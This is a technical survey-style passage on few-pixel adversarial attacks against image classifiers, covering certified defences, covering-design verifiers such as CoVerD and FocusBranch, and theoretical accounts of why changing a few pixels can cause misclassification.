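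Changing one pixel can change each distance by at most one. The attacker can therefore move the image one pixel farther from the nearest box and one pixel closer to the nearest box with another label, which narrows the difference between the two distances by two. If an image is 10 pixels from the nearest "3" box and 37 from the nearest box with any other label, the difference is 27, and the prediction stays "3" as long as the attacker changes fewer than half that many pixels, which means at most 13.

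Training starts with boxes around randomly chosen training images, extending 0.1 in each direction for every pixel. Gradient descent then adjusts the boxes' limits to increase the certified radii. Because the distance is a count, it has no useful gradient, so Pal and colleagues replace it during training with the total amount by which the pixels lie outside their ranges.

Box-NN's median certified radius was 13 on MNIST, compared with 12 for block voting with a run-off. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 grey images of clothing, it was 22, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's method. At small radii, some settings of the earlier methods had higher certified accuracy. Pal and colleagues found the boxes hard to train on more complex datasets and give no results for colour photographs.

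They justify the boxes with a theorem about where images lie. If a classifier withstands changes to r of n values with a small error rate, at least one class must place nearly all its images in a region with a volume of at most

C × exp(−r²/n),

where the space of all possible images has a volume of 1 and C is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the classifier. For r = 13 and n = 784, the exponential is 0.81, so the theorem allows the region to fill four-fifths of the space or more. It says very little about MNIST at the radii that Box-NN achieves, and the measured radii are better evidence for the method. Pal and colleagues also prove a partial converse: if the regions of different classes are small and far enough apart in pixel distance, a robust classifier exists.

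### Checking every set of pixels in an existing network

These guarantees do not apply to an ordinary network that classifies whole images directly. To certify such a network, a verifier has to show that, for every set of r pixels, no combination of colours changes the predicted class. An MNIST image has 1.6 × 10^10 sets of four pixels, 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five and 3.2 × 10^14 sets of six.

A verifier can check all possible colours for a chosen set of pixels at once. It lets those pixels take any value from 0 to 1, keeps the others fixed and calculates a lower bound on the margin. The calculation approximates each rectified linear unit with straight lines above and below its true output. If the bound is positive, no change to those pixels can cause an error. If it is negative, the result is undecided, because the approximation may have made the bound lower than the true minimum margin.

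A proof for a large set also covers all its subsets. Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen used this in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks* (2023), which introduced a verifier called Calzone. It looks for large blocks of pixels that together contain every small set. With seven pixels and a budget of two, for instance, there are 21 pairs, but seven blocks of three are enough:

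{1,2,4}, {2,3,5}, {3,4,6}, {4,5,7}, {1,5,6}, {2,6,7}, {1,3,7}.

Every pair appears in exactly one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design.

Calzone tests each block with the fast bound and splits any undecided block into smaller ones that cover the same sets. When a block is as small as the budget, an exact but slow solver either proves it safe or finds an adversarial image. Larger blocks require fewer tests but leave more results undecided, so Calzone first samples blocks of up to 99 pixels to find the sizes that should take the least time.

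Small coverings are hard to construct for a given image size. In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) report that Calzone's coverings were on average four times the best-known lower limit on size when up to four pixels could change, and eight times the limit for five pixels. Calzone often failed to finish a five-pixel proof within five hours.

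Their own verifier, CoVerD, starts with an efficient covering for a much larger imaginary image and deletes the pixels that don't exist in the real one. Deleting pixels 5, 6 and 7 from the example shrinks the blocks to {1,2,4}, {2,3}, {3,4}, {4}, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, which still contain every pair of the remaining four pixels. Because the blocks differ in size, CoVerD can use slightly fewer than the lower limit for equal blocks.

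One covering in the experiments starts with 1,508,598 imaginary pixels, and its geometry gives the same number of blocks. Each block keeps about 46 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image. About 1.5 million tests, plus more for the blocks that need splitting, can therefore replace 2.4 trillion. Storing the original covering would take 124 gigabytes, so CoVerD generates each block on demand.

For images that the networks classify robustly, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at verifying robustness to four changed pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also completed some proofs for six changed pixels within 42 minutes.

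### Proving more with each bound

CoVerD lets all 46 pixels in a block change at once, although the attacker may change only five. A later version, CoVerD+top-t-GP, takes the attacker's pixel limit into account when computing a lower bound on the margin. Suppose the estimated margin is 0.85 and an image has six pixels that can lower it by at most 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If all six change, the bound is 0.85 − 1.7 = −0.85. If only two may change, the margin falls by at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so the bound is 0.85 − 0.9 = −0.05.

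*FocusBranch* (Deng, He et al., 2026) resolves such undecided cases by specifying some of the changed pixels. If the third pixel is one of the two, its worst partner is the first, and the bound is 0.85 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.05. This positive bound proves every pair containing the third pixel safe in one step. The same method works for the fourth, fifth and sixth pixels. Only the pair of the first and second pixels remains undecided, so the exact solver has to check it.

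On an MNIST image with a budget of five changed pixels, specifying one of them creates 784 cases that together cover all 2.4 trillion possible sets. FocusBranch then specifies further pixels in any cases that the bound doesn't prove. It can also use covering designs to require that some of the changed pixels lie within a larger group. Before starting, it samples both kinds of cases to estimate which plan will be faster.

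Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks with a time limit of 30 minutes per image (60 for the largest network). They first excluded images with a known adversarial change within the pixel limit, found mostly with σ-zero. FocusBranch proved robustness in 99.8% of the remaining cases with three pixels, 98.8% with four and 86.6% with five. With six pixels, it did so in 367 of 646 cases, or 57%.

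The table gives results for a budget of five pixels on five of the networks, each tested on 100 images. The times are averages for successful proofs.

| Network | Neurons | Images left to prove | FocusBranch | Seconds | CoVerD+top-t-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 68 | 47 | 192 | 9 |
| The same, trained against sparse changes | 1,000 | 70 | 61 | 188 | 31 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 67 | 67 | 49 | 64 |
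| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 49 | 34 | 169 | 28 |
| Fashion-MNIST, larger convolutional | 4,504 | 54 | 32 | 305 | 6 |

The convolutional MNIST network classified 94 of the 100 images correctly. Known attacks succeeded on 27 of those, and FocusBranch proved the other 67 safe, so the network's robust accuracy on the 100 images is exactly 67%. With six changed pixels, it is between 55% and 62%.

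Across the 11 networks tested with five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, CoVerD+top-t-GP proved 375, and CoVerD proved 100. FocusBranch leads partly because it processes many cases at once on graphics cards, which CoVerD+top-t-GP can't do. This matters most on convolutional networks, where FocusBranch less often starts by specifying only some of the changed pixels.

Exact proofs are still infeasible for networks of the size used in most attack experiments. On the largest network in the study, which had 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine MNIST images safe with a budget of three pixels, taking 13 minutes on average. On the only CIFAR-10 network, which had 4,852 neurons, it proved four of five images safe with the same budget. Deng and colleagues didn't try larger budgets on either network because the fast bounds were already so loose that the exact solver had to do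 most of the work.

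## What few-pixel attacks show about how classifiers fail

Attacks and proofs can establish how many pixels it takes to cause an error, but not why so few are enough. Researchers disagree about whether few-pixel and dense attacks succeed for the same reason.

### Many tiny changes or one large one

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave an explanation of dense adversarial examples that rests on simple addition:

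1. A network behaves much like a linear function of its inputs.
2. An attacker can shift every input slightly in the direction that lowers the margin.
3. Each shift has a tiny effect, but the effects add up, and the total grows with the number of inputs.
4. An image has thousands of inputs, so a change too faint to notice can cause an error.

Su and colleagues replied that this accumulation "might not be necessary" to explain why natural images are so sensitive, because they had fooled networks on many images by changing one pixel in each.

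In a linear model with equal weights, an attacker must change dozens of pixels to match the effect of a small change to every pixel. Suppose the margin of a CIFAR-10 image falls by 1 for each unit of change in any of its 3,072 colour values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 lowers the margin by 3,072 × 8/255 = 96.4. Turning one pixel from black to white, or the reverse, lowers it by at most 3, so an attacker would need 33 such pixels to match the dense change. The successful one-pixel changes on CIFAR-10 moved each channel by an average of 123 to 145 out of 255, and at that size the attacker would need 57 to 67 pixels.

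One-pixel attacks do succeed, so either real networks and images must differ from this model, or their margins must be small.

In the equal-weights model, one pixel is enough if the margin is below 3, but so is a dense shift of 3/3,072 per value, about a quarter of one step on the 0 to 255 scale. A one-pixel error on such an image is not evidence against accumulation, which predicts that this faint dense shift would work too. Small margins probably explain many of the one-pixel successes on the original CIFAR-10 test set, where the wrong labels won with low average confidence. A direct test would be to find the smallest dense shift that fools the network on each image where a one-pixel attack succeeds.

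The network may also be far more sensitive to some pixels than to others. For one pixel to have as much effect as the dense change, its weights would have to be about 33 times as large as the other pixels' weights. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a smaller imbalance. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L2 attacks, adding the gradient's top-ranked pixel lowered the margin by 0.110 on average, while adding a low-ranked pixel lowered it by 0.013.

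Finally, a classifier's response to a single pixel may not be linear. In the gradient-masking example, a black pixel affects the margin only once its brightness passes 0.5. A dense shift of 8/255 has no effect through that pixel, but turning it white causes an error. Accumulation can't explain such a failure. Real networks do respond non-linearly to full pixel changes, which is why gradients predict the effects of these changes so poorly. For the top-ranked pixels, though, the non-linearity tended to make the changes less effective than the gradient predicted. On the same L2 network, the predicted fall was 0.564 and the true fall was 0.110. These measurements come from images that had survived almost 1,000 steps of an attack, so images that are easier to attack may behave differently.

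Effects also accumulate in few-pixel attacks, on a smaller scale. The effects of separate pixels are nearly additive, so an attack with 20 pixels can combine 20 moderate effects. Even a single pixel influences many units inside the network, and these small effects could add up in later layers. In the AllConv network that Su and colleagues attacked, the first layer has 96 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, so a pixel away from the border enters 9 × 96 = 864 sums. In their Network in Network, which has 192 first-layer filters of 5 by 5 pixels, it enters 25 × 192 = 4,800.

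The one-pixel results therefore support a limited version of the reply: some errors don't require changes to many pixels. They don't show that dense errors have another cause. Su and colleagues themselves list success rates of 93.67% on Network in Network and 90.93% on VGG for a one-step dense attack, compared with 35.20% and 31.40% for one pixel. (The dense results come from a different experiment, so only the large gap is informative.)

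### Few pixels, but a large change

The reply also treats a one-pixel change as a small perturbation, which is true of its pixel count but not its Euclidean length. The table extends the earlier comparison between a one-pixel change and a dense shift to cover larger budgets and larger images.

| Change | Image size | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel from black to white | any | 1.73 |
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 32 by 32 | 1.74 |
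| 20 pixels from black to white | any | 7.75 |
| 50 pixels from black to white | any | 12.25 |
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 224 by 224 | 12.17 |

On CIFAR-10, changing 20 pixels at full strength has about the same L2 norm as shifting every pixel value by 36/255, which anyone would notice. On ImageNet, a change within the usual budget of 50 pixels can have about the same L2 norm as shifting every pixel value by 8/255.

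The dense change has far more effect on the equal-weights model than the sparse change of the same length, 96.4 compared with 3. The ratio is 32, the square root of the number of pixels. Spreading a change of a given length over many pixels has the most effect when all pixels matter equally, so concentrating it on a few helps only when they don't. Successful few-pixel attacks are therefore better evidence of uneven or non-linear sensitivity than of sensitivity to small changes.

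### Whether dense robustness carries over

Networks trained to resist dense attacks can still be vulnerable to few-pixel attacks, which suggests that the two kinds of error have different causes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested nine publicly available CIFAR-10 networks, five trained against L-infinity attacks and four against L2 attacks. With 20 pixels, robust accuracy was 3.1% to 11.8% under the paper's gradient-guided random search and 4.7% to 13.7% under sparse-AutoAttack.

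An ordinary network fails with far fewer pixels than one with dense training, so dense training gives some protection against sparse attacks, even though those figures suggest almost none. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under sparse-AutoAttack for three networks of similar design, on 1,000 or 2,000 images. A dash means that budget was not tested.

| Pixels | Ordinary | Trained against L-infinity | Trained against L2 |
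|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6 | – | – |
| 5 | 5.7 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 31.3 |
| 15 | – | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 20 | – | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| 30 | – | 0.7 | 0.0 |

Five pixels do about as much damage to the ordinary network as 20 do to the densely trained ones. Some of the added robustness may come from extra data rather than the dense training, because both densely trained networks also learned from artificially generated images.

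The benefit is less clear on ImageNet. The next table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that neither sparse-AutoAttack nor the gradient-guided search could break.

| Network | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 15.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training (Salman) | 16.9 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity training (Wong) | 14.8 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
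| XCiT transformer, L-infinity training | 42.9 | 23.4 | 11.7 |

With 20 pixels, the three ResNet-50s are too close to rank. At 50 and 100 pixels, the models trained against dense attacks lead by only a few points. The comparison somewhat understates their advantage, because this training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and images misclassified before the attack also count as failures.

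The transformer is much more robust than the other networks. The test included no ordinary transformer, so this robustness could come from the design, the training or both. On CIFAR-10, the only transformer among the five L-infinity networks also had the highest robust accuracy under the gradient-guided search, at 8.5% compared with 3.1% to 5.0% for the others. This makes the design a plausible cause.

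On MNIST, training against dense perturbations can make a network more vulnerable to sparse ones. Croce and Hein's L-infinity-trained network was easier to break with 15 pixels than their ordinary one, possibly because a network can resist moderate changes by ignoring any brightness below a threshold, as in the gradient-masking example, but a pixel that turns fully white still crosses that threshold.

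The limits on pixel changes in adversarial training help explain why it gives only partial protection. With an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the network never trains on full-range pixel changes, which are about 32 times as large. An L1 budget of 12 allows full-range changes to up to four pixels. In Zhong and Liu's 20-pixel tests, the L1-trained network was about three times as robust as the L-infinity and L2 networks, but far less robust than the best network trained against sparse changes.

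### Following one pixel through the network

The authors of the one-pixel attack also studied what the changed pixel does inside a network. In *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su introduced propagation maps, which compare a network's internal outputs for the original and the attacked image. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of outputs, called a feature map. For every position in the grid, a propagation map shows the largest difference across the layer's filters, or the average difference. (The printed formula subtracts the attacked value from the original without taking the absolute value, so as written it would miss increases. The abstract speaks of absolute differences.)

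In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the effect of a successful one-pixel change began as a small spot and spread through the layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the feature map, and in some places the difference was close to the largest value in the original map.

A pixel's influence is expected to spread, because each 3 by 3 filter passes it to the immediate neighbours. The affected square grows by two pixels in width at each layer, so after 16 layers it can be 33 pixels wide, which covers a CIFAR-10 image. The strength of the effect is more informative than its spread, because the influence could have faded on the way.

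A changed pixel can strongly influence a network without causing an error. Vargas and Su moved the changed pixel to positions where the attack failed. In one image, the pixel's influence almost vanished by the last layer. In a picture of a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence fell from 99% to 52%. The influence spread similarly in a picture of an airplane, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

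The attacked pixels tended to lie nearer the centre of the image in the 318 successful attacks than in the 682 failed ones. The average size of the difference in each layer was too similar in the two groups to tell them apart.

A likely reason is that the map records how much the features change but not which class benefits. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are two features in the last layer and the margin is 3 × h₁. Lowering either feature by 1 produces an equally bright spot on the map, but lowering h₁ reduces the margin by 3, while lowering h₂ doesn't change it. The maps therefore show that a single pixel can substantially change the features in the final layers, but they don't explain why one pixel causes an error and another doesn't.

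### Why neighbouring pixels often work too

In a second experiment, Vargas and Su tested how much the pixel's exact position matters. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each successful attack, they applied the same colour change to one of the eight neighbouring pixels instead, and separately to one pixel chosen at random from the whole image.

| | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Images fooled by the original attack | 59% | 33% |
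| Same change at a neighbouring pixel | 33.1% | 31.3% |
| Same change at a random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |

The last two rows are shares of the successful attacks. The change was seven to ten times as likely to work next to its original position as at a random one, whereas in the equal-weights model it would usually work almost anywhere. This is direct evidence that sensitivity is uneven and that vulnerable pixels are grouped in regions rather than isolated.

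Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields, each the patch of the image that feeds into a single unit. Neighbouring pixels share many of these patches. With 3 by 3 filters, each pixel lies in nine patches and shares six of them with the pixel beside it and four with a diagonal neighbour. The similar rates for two very different networks fit this account.

Another explanation is that neighbouring pixels in an image usually belong to the same part of the same object and have similar colours, so making the same change one pixel away produces a similar picture. The exact position still matters a great deal, since about two-thirds of the changes failed when moved by one pixel. Repeating the test on networks with different filter sizes would help distinguish the two explanations.

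Vargas and Su also hypothesize that the changed pixel draws the network's attention away from the object, but they did not test this.

### Hiding the right answer or suggesting a wrong one

A classifier mislabels an image when a wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so an attacker can lower the correct class's score, raise a wrong class's score, or both. In *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025) call changes that hide the true class "obscuring noise" and changes that steer the network towards a particular wrong class "leading noise".

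Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a cat a score of 4.1 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog". Changing one pixel could obscure the right answer by lowering the "cat" score to 3.1, or suggest a wrong one by raising the "dog" score to 4.2. Either change puts "dog" ahead by 0.1. In practice, changing a pixel can do some of each, so the two types are better understood as ends of a scale.

The one-pixel attack on AlexNet fits this distinction. It aimed only to lower the probability of the true class, and the wrong labels AlexNet chose had low probabilities, as expected if the noise mostly obscured the true class.

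Lin and colleagues argue that dense attacks can't reveal such patterns because they alter nearly every pixel. Their own attack starts from a dense perturbation and removes as many changes as it can while keeping the attack effective. They illustrate it with an ImageNet picture of a panda, using changes computed on one network, VGG-16, and tested on another, VGG-19:

| Attack | Colour values changed | VGG-19's label | Confidence | Seconds |
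|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attack (I-FGSM) | 150,523 | mink | 98.6% | 0.52 |
| BruSLeAttack | 425 | panda | 13.5% | 36.9 |
| Their sparse attack | 4 | mink | 97.9% | 3.86 |

Sparse attacks are more useful for diagnosis than dense ones, even if both exploit the same weakness. An investigator can test all 16 combinations of keeping and restoring four changed values to see exactly which ones matter, but can't test every combination of 150,523 changed values.

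The panda, however, is a single chosen example, and an unusually favourable one. Changing four values made a second network almost certain of the wrong label, whereas few-pixel attacks on ImageNet often need dozens of pixels to fool even the network they were designed for. The example also doesn't show that the changes are meaningful to people, since we can know that a pixel raises the score for "mink" without knowing what the network associates with minks.

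### A proof that some changes must succeed

Some researchers have asked whether any classifier could avoid these errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat an image as a point in a cube with n dimensions, one for each input value between 0 and 1. Their theorem on sparse changes applies to any classifier and any class that it assigns to at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or can be misclassified by changing at most k values, with a probability of at least

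1 − 2U × exp(−k²/n).

U is the highest density of the class. It is 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over the whole cube, and it rises as they become more concentrated.

The proof relies on the other labels covering at least half of the cube. In n dimensions, when n is large, a region that big can be reached from almost every point of the cube by changing a modest number of values. The points more than k changes away have a total volume of at most 2 × exp(−k²/n). If a class has maximum density U, the share of its images among those points is therefore at most 2U × exp(−k²/n).

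With U = 1, the theorem guarantees a 99% chance of an error when k is 65 input values for an MNIST image, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 894 for ImageNet. Because k grows with the square root of n, the share of the image that must change shrinks as images get larger.

But U = 1 describes random noise, which no classifier could label reliably. If every pixel of an MNIST class is limited to half of its range, U is 2^784, and the same guarantee requires changing 656 of the 784 pixels. If each pixel is limited to a third of its range, the theorem gives no useful bound. Real digits are even more concentrated, because many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black. The theorem therefore can't explain why attacks on ordinary MNIST networks need to change only seven to nine pixels on half of the images.

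Shafahi and colleagues list this concentration among the ways to escape their bounds. Another is to let the classifier answer "don't know", though an attacker could still push images into that category. They conclude that the question in their title is ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

The experiments by Shafahi and colleagues are also relevant to the accumulation argument, which relies heavily on the number of inputs. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels by repeating each pixel, which gives 3,136 inputs, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image has. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool than the classifier for the enlarged digits, with or without adversarial training. The number of inputs alone can't explain that difference, and they attribute much of it to the greater complexity of the photographs. They measured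 the changes needed to fool each classifier by Euclidean length, so the comparison is about dense attacks.

### One more changed input than there are classes

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, predict a much smaller number. They argue that in a network with m classes, changing about m + 1 inputs should be enough to reach any target label. Their reasoning applies to networks built from rectified linear units, which are linear within each of many small regions:

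1. Choose m + 1 inputs that may change and freeze all the others.
2. Take any image from the target class, and trace how the network's m scores change along a straight line from the original image to that one.
3. Within the current region, solve for changes to the chosen inputs that move the scores along the same path. There are m scores to control and at least m inputs to adjust, so a solution normally exists.
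4. When the path turns or the region ends, solve again, until the scores equal those of the target image.

The extra input lets the procedure continue when it would otherwise get stuck at the edge of a region. The procedure may take thousands of steps, but it always changes the same inputs, so the L0 norm never exceeds m + 1. Under the L2 norm, the small steps could add up to a large change, so the argument fails. This is one way sparse attacks differ in principle from dense ones.

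Choosing which inputs to change also helps the attacker. In a simpler model, Shamir and colleagues divide the input space into about a million cells with 20 random flat boundaries. To reach a given cell by changing one input, the attacker needs an input that moves the point in the right direction relative to all 20 boundaries, and only about one in a million does. Two inputs can be combined in different proportions, so each pair can produce 40 of the roughly one million possible patterns of directions. In an experiment with 250 inputs, the 31,125 pairs together covered about 35% of the patterns, and the share rose quickly with more inputs.

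An experiment on MNIST tested the main prediction, using a small network with one hidden layer and 95.72% accuracy. Changing the same 11 pixels in different ways made the network classify a 7 as each of the other nine digits. The experiment found no solution with 10 pixels. The network's scores for one altered 7 matched its scores for a chosen 3 to two decimal places.

The argument's main weakness is that it lets inputs take any value, including values far outside the valid range, so the 11-pixel result is not guaranteed to hold for real images. Shamir and colleagues suggest changing more inputs by smaller amounts to stay within the range, but they don't quantify the trade-off.

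The number m + 1 is also a poor estimate of how many inputs an actual attack must change. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it is 1,001. Sparse-RS made VGG-16 give a randomly chosen label on 98.2% of images by changing 150 pixels, or at most 450 colour values, all within the valid range. The m + 1 argument is about copying all 1,000 scores of another image, which is much harder than raising one score above the rest.

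The prediction also doesn't hold for every classifier. Hammoudeh and Lowd's block-voting method had a median certified radius of 12 pixels on MNIST, so for half of the images, changing 11 pixels to any values cannot alter the label. Each of its networks casts a whole vote, so the total changes in steps and an attacker can't shift it gradually. Shamir and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training should not affect whether such examples exist. That may be true when pixel values are unlimited, but within the valid range, attacks on the densely trained CIFAR-10 networks had to change about four times as many pixels.

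### When keeping the label is the mistake

All these results count a changed prediction as an error, which is correct only if the picture still shows the same thing. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* notes that a change that turns an image into a different class doesn't produce a misclassification. The theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* doesn't include this condition. If a 3 were redrawn as an 8 and the network correctly answered "8", the theorem would count the new image as an adversarial example.

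Jacobsen and colleagues, and later Tramèr and colleagues, studied the opposite failure on MNIST. In their invariance attacks, a small change alters the digit that people see, but the classifier keeps its original answer, which is now wrong.

Pixel budgets are especially likely to allow changes to the correct label on MNIST, because a few pixels at full strength can form a pen stroke. Suppose adding a bar of 5 by 2 pixels turns a 1 into a 7 for human readers. The bar changes only 10 pixels, so a classifier with a certified radius of 12 pixels on the original image must still label the new one "1", and the certificate guarantees a mistake. A dense perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel is too faint to draw the bar.

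If the 1 and the 7 differ in 10 pixels and a classifier labels both correctly, their certified radii can add up to at most 9. Otherwise some image between them would lie within both radii, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. At least one of the digits must therefore have a radius of 4 or less, regardless of the training method.

Ordinary attacks rarely expose this conflict because the attacker chooses pixels for their effect on the network. In Papernot and colleagues' test, people could still read most digits after around a hundred pixels had been changed. An attacker who chose pixels for their effect on people could make them see a different digit by changing far fewer.

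The best median certified radii on MNIST are now 12 and 13 pixels, already enough for a short stroke to change a digit. Raising them further may reward classifiers for ignoring real differences between digits. This should be less of a problem for photographs at the usual budgets, since changing 20 scattered pixels seldom turns a cat into a dog. For digits, a fair test at large budgets would compare the classifier's labels for the altered images with people's labels.
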